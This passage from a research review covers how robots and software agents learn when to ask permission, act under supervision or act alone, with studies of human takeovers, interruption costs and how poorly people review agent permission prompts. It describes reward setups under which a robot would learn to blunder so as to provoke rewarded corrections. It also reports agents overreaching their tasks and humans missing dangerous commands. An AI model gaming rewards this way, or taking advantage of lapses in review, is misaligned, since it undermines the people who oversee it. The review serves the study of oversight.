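The theorem implies that the system becomes only as autonomous as the operator believes it should be. If the operator wrongly thinks that the robot can't handle light traffic and will never permit a higher level of autonomy there, more experience won't change the outcome. The theorem also holds when the operator trusts the robot too much, in which case the system converges on too much autonomy.

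The assumption of fixed probabilities is also doubtful, since people change their minds as they watch a machine work. Basich and colleagues reply that the person's responses will eventually settle if the robot's abilities stay the same, and suggest a training period to speed this up. A software update that changes those abilities would restart the settling process.

### How many answers the simulations needed

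Basich and colleagues ran three simulated experiments, each repeated ten times. In the first, the campus robot made the same delivery in every episode. In the second, the start and destination changed at random. In the third, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. At crosswalks and doors, the robot could initially only ask for approval or let a person do the action. The car had the same two options before it entered the oncoming lane. Once in the lane, where stopping to wait for an answer would be dangerous, it could drive under supervision or hand control to a person.

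The table shows the percentage of actions that the robot took at each level in the first experiment.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done by the human | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Approved first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsupervised | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

The share of approval-first actions fell from 45.8% to 0 by episode 100 and was also 0 in episode 150. Human involvement rose from 58% of actions in the first episode to 88% in episode 25, when the robot was testing supervised operation, and later fell. By the end, the robot either acted alone or handed over control. Basich and colleagues say it stopped using the two middle levels because of the costs in this particular task.

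The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to come close to the best level in every state it could still reach on the fixed route, and about 375 to do the same across the whole campus with random routes. These signals came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to label examples separately. The car needed fewer than 60 signals to reach the best level in almost 90% of states.

On the fixed route and in the driving task, the systems never learned the best level in about 10% of states. Once a system finds a good plan, it stops visiting other states, which violates the theorem's assumption that it keeps encountering all of them. Roadworks could later force the robot into one of these states. If its initial profile still applied there, it would ask for approval or hand over control, which is a reasonable fallback. With random routes, the robot reached the best level in about 95% of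 states by episode 150 and close to 100% by episode 450.

All the responses came from simulated people. Level-optimality measures how well the system adapted to their response probabilities, so these results are evidence about the learning method but can't be used to estimate how many answers a real operator would have to give.

### Consistent answers that look random

As with the light and heavy doors, a person's consistent answers can look random to a robot that lacks a feature the person uses. The theorem can still hold, but the outcome may be of little use. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them, and doesn't record which kind each door is. It converges on the level with the lowest cost for an average door, so a person may have to open every door.

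In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, their 2020 follow-up, Basich and colleagues add a search for the missing feature. It draws on features that the robot's sensors or other sources can supply but its model doesn't yet use:

1. The system finds a situation that it has met at least 30 times and in which, for some action, it cannot predict any response with enough confidence (apparently 95% in the experiments).
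2. It calculates how strongly each unused feature correlates with the responses in that situation.
3. It retrains the response model with the highest-scoring feature, using three quarters of the data.
4. It keeps the feature if predictions improve enough on the remaining quarter and no situation that was predictable before becomes unpredictable.

Suppose a robot has made eight requests at each of five crosswalks, one of which has a blocked view. The operator refused all eight requests there and approved the other 32, so visibility has a correlation of 1 with the answers. If the crosswalk with the blocked view and one of the clear ones are on one-way streets, street type has a correlation of only 0.61, and the system picks visibility. If only the crosswalk with the blocked view were on a one-way street, both features would have a correlation of 1, and nobody could tell from the data which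 one the operator uses.

The experiment included decoys of this kind. In one building, door colour matched door size exactly, and street type matched visibility with a single exception. The robot began with only two features, the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open or closed. With random routes, the modified system added the features that the simulated person used and reached the best level in nearly all states, while the standard system improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed route, the standard system reached the best level in less than 40% of the states it had visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the modified system, despite receiving over 100 more feedback signals. The modified system still failed to find the missing crosswalk feature on the fixed route, because the robot used only one crosswalk and had no others to compare it with.

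The method cannot recover a feature that the robot has no way to detect, such as visibility in the original crosswalk example. The robot could instead record a stand-in, such as which crosswalk it is at. This would account for blind corners, which don't move, but not for fog. Basich and colleagues warn that a stand-in may mislead the robot in places where the stand-in doesn't correlate with the missing feature. They are also considering a signal that lets operators say they don't know instead of guessing.

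### Operators with different habits

Answers can also look random because they come from different people. Mahmud and colleagues' model adds each operator's condition to the state and keeps separate response probabilities for each operator in each condition. They compared it with the original single-operator model in two simulations.

In the first, a drone photographed four locations with help from an operator who could be available, partly available or busy. The new model learned the best level in 100% of states. The original reached only 78% because it averaged over the operator's conditions. When the planners knew the true response probabilities from the start, the new model reduced the cost to the person from 144 to 24. Its reward for the photography was lower (213 compared with 260), so its advantage came from using less of the operator's time.

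In the second simulation, a delivery vehicle had two remote operators. One was sometimes busy, and the other answered consistently 80% of the time on a stable connection and 70% on an unstable one. With the weather and time of day held fixed, the vehicle eventually chose the best level for every action it took under both models. When these conditions varied, the share of actions at the best level fell as low as 70% under the original model. The vehicle also asked the operators about twice as many questions under that model as under the other.

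Estimating separate probabilities for each operator and condition requires more data. Two operators with three conditions each make six times as many situations, and a new operator has no history. Policy shaping needs only one number per person, C. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends it to several trainers and estimates each trainer's C during learning.

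*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends this approach. Its method alternates between estimating which actions are right, using the weighted labels and the agent's own experience, and using those results to estimate how reliable each trainer is. A trainer with C = 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so a yes from that trainer counts against an action. In a Pac-Man simulation, agents that assumed C = 0.8 did badly when the true value was much lower, while agents that estimated C did well throughout. When the true value was 0.8, assuming it worked slightly better than estimating it.

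A single reliability score makes sense only if every question has one right answer. Two careful operators may disagree about how much traffic is too much, and the method would rate the one who differs from the majority as unreliable. This is a poor basis for permission, because the robot needs the consent of the operator on duty, whatever the others would have answered. Mahmud and colleagues' model fits that case better because it predicts each person's answer regardless of who is right.

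### Predicting answers to similar requests

Software agents that use many tools need to learn from even fewer answers per situation, because they rarely make exactly the same request twice. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a gateway that predicts whether a person would approve a tool call, such as writing a file or running a database command. It assumes that the person has an unobserved risk tolerance f(x) for each request x, and that:

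P(approval) = Φ(f(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, f = 0 gives 50% and f = 1 gives 84%. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered data, gives each request a mean estimate of f and a standard deviation. Uncertainty about f moves the predicted probability of approval towards 50%, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 67% instead of 84%.

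The designer specifies how similar any two requests are in tool, context and time. If a person approves writing to one folder, the predicted chance of approval rises for a neighbouring folder. If they refuse to let the agent delete a database table, the chance falls for a command that empties a table. Answers count for less as they age, since a person's tolerance may change.

The gateway allows a request if the predicted approval is above a high threshold, blocks it if the prediction is below a low one, and asks otherwise. Predicted approval for an unfamiliar tool starts near 50%, so the gateway asks. Horvitz's LookOut makes a similar choice, but Horvitz calculated the thresholds from the harm and gain of an action. Ou uses the same two thresholds for every request, so the harm a wrong prediction would do affects the decision only insofar as the person is less likely to approve harmful requests.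 The method also doesn't account for how disruptive it is to ask the person. It doesn't plan beyond the current request, though it could supply a planner with approval probabilities.

The paper proves no theorem and tests the method only in simulation, with 18 tools and 1,500 requests in each of six runs. The simulated approver followed the same formula for P(approval) that the gateway assumes, and its tolerance changed abruptly halfway through. Between the learning phase and the final test, the gateway decided 68% of requests by itself and was right on 97.3% of them. A version that learned about each tool separately was right on 69%. For writing to a test folder, which the gateway had never asked about, it was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the version that learned tool by tool.

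Over the 940 requests after the learning phase, the gateway asked 508 questions. In the final test phase, it still asked questions about an average of 36% of requests, well above Ou's target of 10–15%. Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an average error of about 0.2, mostly because it was underconfident about unfamiliar requests.

Contrary to Ou's expectation, the gateway did not learn more from questions in the uncertain range than from questions chosen at random. With the same number of questions, it judged 76.5% of borderline cases correctly using uncertain-range questions and 78.4% using random ones. The difference is small and varied between runs, but random questions also did better when the approver's tolerance never changed. Ou's explanation is that the gateway stops asking about a type of request once it becomes confident about it, so it cannot correct a mistaken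 estimate or detect a change. A prediction near 50% is also an imperfect guide to how much the gateway can learn, because it may reflect either a lack of data or a person who has approved half of many similar requests. In the second case, another answer adds little.

Erskine and colleagues found the opposite in most of their simulations. In one, an agent controlled the insulin doses of three virtual patients. With labels on its most uncertain actions, the agent kept their blood glucose in the target range 54%, 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50%, 70% and 80% with labels on random actions. The results may differ from Ou's partly because this agent always sent its most uncertain actions for labelling, however confident it had become, whereas Ou's gateway stops asking once a prediction leaves the uncertain range.

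Neither study used real people. Ou notes that no public dataset follows one person's approvals and refusals as their tolerance changes during a project, so nobody can yet check how quickly such changes happen. A designer could check for them by having the gateway randomly send the person some requests it would otherwise allow automatically. If it did this for one request in 20, it would first ask the person, on average, at the twentieth request of that type after a change. Without such checks, the gateway would detect the change only if the person intervened without being asked.

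## Predicting when people step in without being asked

A planner that chooses between asking and acting under supervision needs to predict when the supervisor will override it. It can't schedule overrides the way Ou's gateway schedules its questions.

The prediction has two parts, the probability that the person takes over at a given moment (the gate) and what the person then does (the correction). In the competence-aware system, the override probability in λ is the gate, and τ describes where the correction leads. Counting past overrides gives an estimate of the gate, but that estimate is unreliable in situations the robot hasn't met. Robotics researchers have therefore proposed formulas for the gate, partly so that they can simulate supervisors with little effort when they train and compare learning methods.

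### Three formulas for the gate

All three formulas use value functions from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. V(s) is the expected total future reward from state s. Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first. Both serve the same purpose as the cost-to-go, with the sign reversed.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, compare the robot's action with the one the supervisor would have chosen:

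P(takeover) = β if Q(s, supervisor's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

The margin δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor objects. With β at 0.95, a typical setting, the supervisor misses one in 20 bad actions and takes over needlessly at one in 20 acceptable steps. Over 20 acceptable steps, the chance of at least one needless takeover is 64%. The values in the formula can come from a better policy than the supervisor's own, because people can often see that something is going wrong even when they can't do the task well themselves.

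Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a probit model, a standard model of yes-or-no choices:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, person's action) − Q expected from the robot − c)

As in Ou's formula, Φ turns a number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the formula uses what they expect the robot to do. If a robot arm moves fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, people step in because they expect it to hit the jar. If the jar is plastic, they are more likely to wait because hitting it would do less damage. If the person's action is better by 2 than the action they expect from the robot, the chance of a takeover is 84% with c = 1 and 16% with c = 3.

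Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the formula with ten people who supervised a real robot arm and intervened at a rate of 30–40%. It predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that no one would take over. They acknowledge that it uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who let a robot fail in a recoverable way before taking control. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

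Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, use recent progress instead:

P(takeover) = α if V(state now) − V(state k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here α is the higher probability, and β has a different meaning from the β in *RLIF*. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that k = 9 and δ = −0.158 best fitted their human data. They describe the gate as a response to stalled progress, but the fitted threshold is negative, so the robot must lose ground over nine steps to trigger it.

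### Eight people supervising a robot

The data came from eight people who already knew how to operate a robot remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs included about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of those steps. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its values to judge every action.

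The value of the robot's current action, relative to the best available action, was nearly the same when people took over as at other moments. Recent progress, however, distinguished takeovers from other moments for every participant and every task. The table shows how well each gate predicted takeovers in held-out data.

| Gate | Predictions that were right | Takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
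| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Random guesses that a person will take over are right as often as people take over, so takeovers must have occurred at about 8.4% of the moments tested. This implies that a takeover had a 17.5% chance when the progress gate predicted one and about a 4.6% chance when it did not. However, more than four in five of the gate's takeover predictions were false alarms.

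Two features of the study may exaggerate the role of progress. People react late, so a nine-step window can also pick up a single bad action from a moment earlier. The paper also describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If their instructions used similar words, those instructions would partly account for the result.

The corrections were often poor. After a typical human correction, reaching the goal would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations, in which people perform the whole task. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases across participants. These scores depend on a reference policy that learned its own way of doing each task, so they may underrate people who do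 it differently, such as by grasping an object from the other side. The simulated Pac-Man teacher had the same flaw.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked whether simulated supervisors lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two tasks, for 48 runs in total. Simulated supervisors with the progress gate ranked the six algorithms in the same order as the real ones. The other two gates matched the human ranking less well, and the action-quality gate favoured a method that imitates corrections. The choice of simulated supervisor can therefore change which algorithm looks best. But the result is weak evidence that the progress gate is right in general, because it comes from only four supervisors and six algorithms, two of which are versions of Q-OIL itself.

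### Learning from a takeover

A robot can also learn to do its task better from takeovers. *RLIF* gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, and trains the robot to maximise this reward. This requires neither a separate measure of success nor good corrections. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car can learn to avoid the situations that lead to hard braking, even though the driver hasn't shown it how to drive.

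Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, provided that people follow their gate:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the supervisor's standard, shortfall of the supervisor's own actions) + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

The supervisor's standard is the policy they judge by. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from that standard or from the supervisor's own actions, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the supervisor's standard earns 95, and the supervisor's own actions earn 60. The first term is then 100 − 95 = 5, but it would be 100 − 60 = 40 for a method that imitates the supervisor's actions.

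In a simulated walking task with a supervisor who scored about 20% of the reference level, the method reached 103% of that level. When the same supervisor intervened at random moments, the method reached only 19%, so most of the useful information was in the timing. With a human supervisor and a real robot arm, the method learned to insert a peg with 100% success in about 20 minutes. But in the comparison with four human supervisors, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that it failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. The tasks and training budgets differed, so the gate may not have caused this failure.

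Q-OIL rewards human corrections instead of penalizing the steps before them. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b, which makes the robot favour the actions people take without forcing it to copy them. However, reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps, so the step that led to a takeover would also gain value.

Suppose b is 0.1 and finishing the task earns a reward of 1. A robot that finishes alone gets a total of 1, while one that makes a mistake, spends ten steps under human control and then finishes gets 2, so a robot trained to maximise this total would learn to make mistakes.

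Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which are learned estimates of Q:

- task critic = task reward + γ × task critic's value of the next step
- optimistic critic = task reward + b if a person is in control + γ × task critic's value of the next step

The robot uses the optimistic critic to choose actions, but that critic takes all its future values from the task critic, which never includes the bonus. Without discounting, the blunder is now worth 1, the same as finishing alone, and the person's first corrective action is worth 1.1. The robot therefore favours the corrective action but gains nothing by blundering to provoke it. The bonus also matters less as takeovers become a smaller share of the stored data. A further term, with a weight of about 0.1, encourages the robot to imitate corrections directly.

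In simulation, the success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with two critics, but fell as the bonus grew with only one. On three tasks with a real robot arm and a single human supervisor, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than other methods with almost 30% less human effort. On two harder tasks that needed two arms, Q-OIL packed a bottle into a bag's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the best alternative, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 30%. The second comparison used ten attempts per method. Most methods did well when simulated supervisors gave perfect corrections, so Q-OIL's advantage depends on supervisors giving imperfect ones.

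### Interventions in web browsing

People supervise software for reasons that rarely arise with a robot arm. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent. The researchers set ten of the tasks, and each participant chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

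Users stepped in to correct errors, to get past pages the agent couldn't handle, and to express preferences. Some realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. None of the three gate formulas covers such late preferences well, because the agent may be making good progress on the instructions it has.

Guo and colleagues grouped the users by how often they intervened, how much they did, how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back:

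- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often and did a lot themselves.
- Collaborative users made short, early corrections and returned control.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.

The researchers chose to use four groups, which average five people each, so other people may not fall into the same types.

They then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The test set had 251 steps, 37 of them interventions, and excluded hands-off users. The best trained model, a version of Google's Gemma with 27 billion parameters, was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as if it had never predicted an intervention. It predicted 16 interventions, of which 8 were real, and missed the other 29. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is relative to the same models before training,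 which were right on only about a fifth of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training but with two examples and time to reason, did slightly better than the trained Gemma on a score that combines false alarms and misses (0.318 compared with 0.302) and slightly worse on a score for timing.

Including the user's earlier actions in the input helped here too. Without them, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.3%.

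Guo and colleagues built the predictor into the browser agent, which asked for input only when it predicted an intervention. Sixteen users rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier one. The score for whether the agent saved them time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, and the study did not assign people to versions at random. Since the predictor misses most interventions, users may have liked being asked less often. Comparing the agent with a version that asked equally rarely, but at random moments, would show whether the timing mattered.

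### What silence means

Most of the time a supervisor does nothing. *RLIF* treats this as a sign that the action was acceptable. In the probit model, doing nothing means only that the expected improvement was not worth c, the effort of taking over, so what it implies about the action depends on the size of c.

Suppose an action is equally likely to be fine or to be worse than the person's own by 2, and the person anticipates it correctly. If c is 1, the person's silence raises the probability that the action is fine from 50% to 84%. If c is 3, the probability rises only to 54%. Silence from a remote operator who must log in and wait for a video link before taking over is therefore weak evidence that the action is fine.

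None of the three gates has a term for whether the person is watching. If the operator in the c = 1 example looks at the screen only half the time, silence raises the probability to 61% instead of 84%. Longer silence doesn't necessarily help, since an operator who has left the room is silent at every step.

People also differ in how they use silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog with rewards and punishments. Their model has three numbers: the chance ε that the trainer misjudges an action, the chance μ₊ of saying nothing about an action that seems right, and the chance μ₋ of saying nothing about one that seems wrong. Then:

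- P(silence, if the action is right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- P(silence, if the action is wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If ε = 0.1, a trainer who rewards good actions and ignores bad ones might have μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. This trainer is silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones, so silence is strong evidence of a mistake. If a trainer only punishes, the two percentages swap and silence is evidence of approval.

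In two studies with volunteers, trainers mainly gave rewards in 125 sessions, gave both rewards and punishments in 93, mainly punished in 6 and did little of either in 3. Some volunteers came from dog-training groups, where reward-only training is common. Among paid online workers, giving both was far more common. Few trainers in any group mainly punished, so treating silence as approval would have been wrong for nearly all of them.

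An override button lets a supervisor object but not praise, so silence from an attentive supervisor is more likely to mean consent than it would be if they could also praise. But telling people that silence will count as approval can make their feedback worse. In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, agents averaged 371 points on one board with labels from people who had been told this, compared with 413 when people received no instruction about silence and 354 with no teacher.

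Loftin and colleagues also built a learner that infers each trainer's habits. Once explicit feedback has shown which actions are right in some situations, the learner can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after right actions or wrong ones. The learner reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. It assumes the habits stay fixed, although some trainers changed theirs during a session.

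Silence may also mean that the response has not arrived yet. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a response could refer to an action 6 to 24 steps earlier. Their learning algorithm, COACH, applies each response to earlier actions and learns nothing from silence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) likewise codes silence as 0, with −1 for criticism and 1 for praise.

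The same group showed that people's feedback on an action depends on how well the agent behaved earlier. Online participants trained a virtual dog whose moves the researchers had fixed in advance. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had taken the same route before, and −10.8 if it had done well. MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the value of the agent's current behaviour. As the agent adopts a good action, V rises towards Q and people praise the action less. Silence late in training can therefore mean that the agent is doing what the person expects.

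### What happens to a planner that ignores history

The only history in the response model λ is the previous level of autonomy. If people respond to the last several steps, λ averages over different histories.

In the worked crossing, the operator overrides 15% of supervised attempts. Suppose this average combines a rate of 2% after a smooth approach, which happens three times in four, and 54% after the robot has hesitated. Using the average, the planner calculates a total of 13.5 for every supervised crossing and 12.5 for asking, so it always asks. The true totals for a supervised crossing are 12.2 after a smooth approach and 17.4 after hesitation, so the robot should cross under supervision in the first case and ask in the second.

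The planner also assigns a small fixed penalty to a wait at the kerb and does not model the chance that the wait itself may prompt the operator to take over. A plan that alternates between requests and waits, which looked attractive in the earlier example, would produce the kind of delay that may lead to a takeover.

Learning the average override rate doesn't fix the problem, because the average changes with the plan. If a new plan makes the robot hesitate on half its approaches, the override rate rises from 15% to 28% even though the operator's habits haven't changed. The planner then adjusts to the new rate, which may change the rate again. This violates level-optimality's assumption that response probabilities are fixed.

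The designer can restore that assumption by adding recent progress to the state. A counter from 0 to 9 of steps since the robot last made progress would multiply the number of states by ten. The counter only approximates the fitted gate, which compares values nine steps apart, and it leaves out the slower change in what people expect from a robot as it improves. The robot would also have to measure progress by its own estimates, whereas the gate in *Q-OIL* uses values from a well-trained reference policy. At a crosswalk where its sensors can't detect that the view is blocked, the robot would record steady progress until the operator takes over.

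## What a request costs and how frequent asking weakens review

In the worked crossing, each request added 1 to the planner's total, and in Basich and colleagues' car simulation it added 2. Both figures were assumptions. To replace them with estimates, a designer has to measure how long the person takes to answer, how much the request disrupts their other work, how long the agent waits, and how much less attention the person gives to later requests. The loss of attention is the hardest to measure because its harm comes later, when an inattentive reviewer approves something they should have stopped.

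### Answering and waiting

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for its task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, and spent 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per request. Another group of 44 answered only 10 requests, because a language model had let the other 8 actions through. They spent 120 seconds on average, or 12 seconds per request. Cutting the number of requests by 44% saved only 16% of the time, probably because the model had removed the easy ones.

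An agent often waits much longer for an answer than the person spends giving it. Users of Friday, the meeting-scheduling agent, took five minutes on average to respond to a dialog box at their desks. How much this wait matters depends on what else the agent can do in the meantime. A robot at a kerb is stuck and may be in somebody's way, whereas a coding agent may be able to work on another file. If it can't, frequent requests use up the time the agent was supposed to save. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

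An agent can make a question less disruptive by delaying it. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied bounded deferral, in which a system holds back a message to avoid disturbing someone, but only up to a time limit. Suppose a person would lose the equivalent of 60 seconds if interrupted now, but only 10 seconds if interrupted in five minutes. If each second of the agent's delay counts as a tenth of a second of the person's time, the total loss from waiting is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, so the agent should wait. If each second of delay counts as a full second, the total is 310 seconds and the agent should ask immediately.

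### Pricing an interruption

A request that takes 8 seconds to answer can disrupt other work for much longer. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) divides an interruption into three phases: preparing to leave the current task, the diversion, and resuming the task. During the diversion, people may also turn to other applications before they go back. The study logged 27 office workers for two weeks, during which they received about 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts an hour. *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2006) measured disruption objectively as resumption lag, the delay before a person gets back to the suspended task.

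Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, instead asked people what they would pay to avoid an interruption, and combined these prices with a prediction of how busy the person was:

expected cost of interruption = sum over the person's possible states of [probability of the state × price of the interruption in that state]

Each person put a dollar price on every kind of interruption in every state. In one example, a phone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent notification the lowest, so the form of a request matters as well as its timing.

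To predict the cost of interrupting someone, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people over their shoulders as they worked and logged their computer activity, calendars, nearby conversation and whether they were facing the screen. The participants then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. With five hours of recordings per person, the resulting model chose the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common level.

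These scores may be too high. The test data were two-second periods chosen at random from the same recordings, and the first person's level changed only about once every 90 seconds. Most test periods therefore had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. The models also transferred poorly. A model trained on one of the two people was right only 28% or 32% of the time for the other, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on three people, including both of them, scored 55% and 66%.

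Because video labelling is impractical outside a laboratory, *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) instead used a pop-up that occasionally asked whether the user was busy. If someone ignored it while using the computer or talking, the program recorded "busy". After several weeks, with 470 to 2,365 labelled moments per person, the models of four users were right 70% to 87% of the time, though the paper gives no baseline for comparison. The pop-ups also interrupted participants, who found them somewhat annoying.

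One BusyBody user set the price of an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. If the model gives a 70% chance that this user is busy, the expected cost is 70 cents. A planner that counts in seconds also needs a value for the person's time. At an assumed $60 an hour, 70 cents equals 42 seconds of that time. Adding 8 seconds for the answer brings the total to 50 seconds. The price is the least reliable input, because people may misjudge how much work they lose to an interruption. The estimate also leaves out any effect on how carefully they review the next request.

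### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Claude Code, a software agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows the user a permission prompt before running a command, unless the user has already allowed commands of that kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review these prompts.

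A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier that can block an agent's actions. The table shows the outcome for all 1,053 commands.

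| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, 943 would have been stopped, so human review would have added only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate. The testers did little to make up for the classifier's mistakes, blocking 5% of the commands it let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

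The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate did not change. On this evidence, asking less often might prevent some of the decline, but it would not make this kind of review reliable, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers may have taken less care than people with something to lose, because they worked in a test environment where a mistaken approval could not damage anything of their own. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

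Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and used the result to support making the classifier the default. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly, and fatigue would explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

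Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

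### What people do with frequent requests

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were acceptable. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, but the contrast shows that people will say no to the agent when a request engages them.

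Plans also give people more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), abstract plans and displays of file changes give reviewers the most information of any type of approval request, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, and even an attentive reviewer cannot tell from the prompt whether that code is dangerous.

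Some people respond to frequent requests by switching them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and automatic approval by the user was one of the causes in 80 of them. We can't tell from public reports how often this happens, but they do show that the time spent answering requests isn't the only drawback of frequent asking, since an agent that asks too often may lose the chance to ask at all.

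Catch rates can be much higher than in Anthropic's test. In Yan's study, participants who answered all 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, while refusing about 6% of the actions that the task required. Harmful proposals were common, at 7 in 18, and each request described the action in plain language. The sessions were also too short for anyone to tire much. Asking less often did not help in this setting. Participants who saw only ten requests, including all seven for actions beyond the task, blocked 53.9% of those actions. No experiment has yet varied the number of requests, their wording and the share of harmful ones separately, so a designer cannot assume that a catch rate measured in one product will hold in another.

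### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Anthropic's test followed each person for one session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a decline over months. They studied pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. A reviewer can approve a pull request, comment on it or ask for changes. The data cover 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten of these pull requests within a seven-month period.

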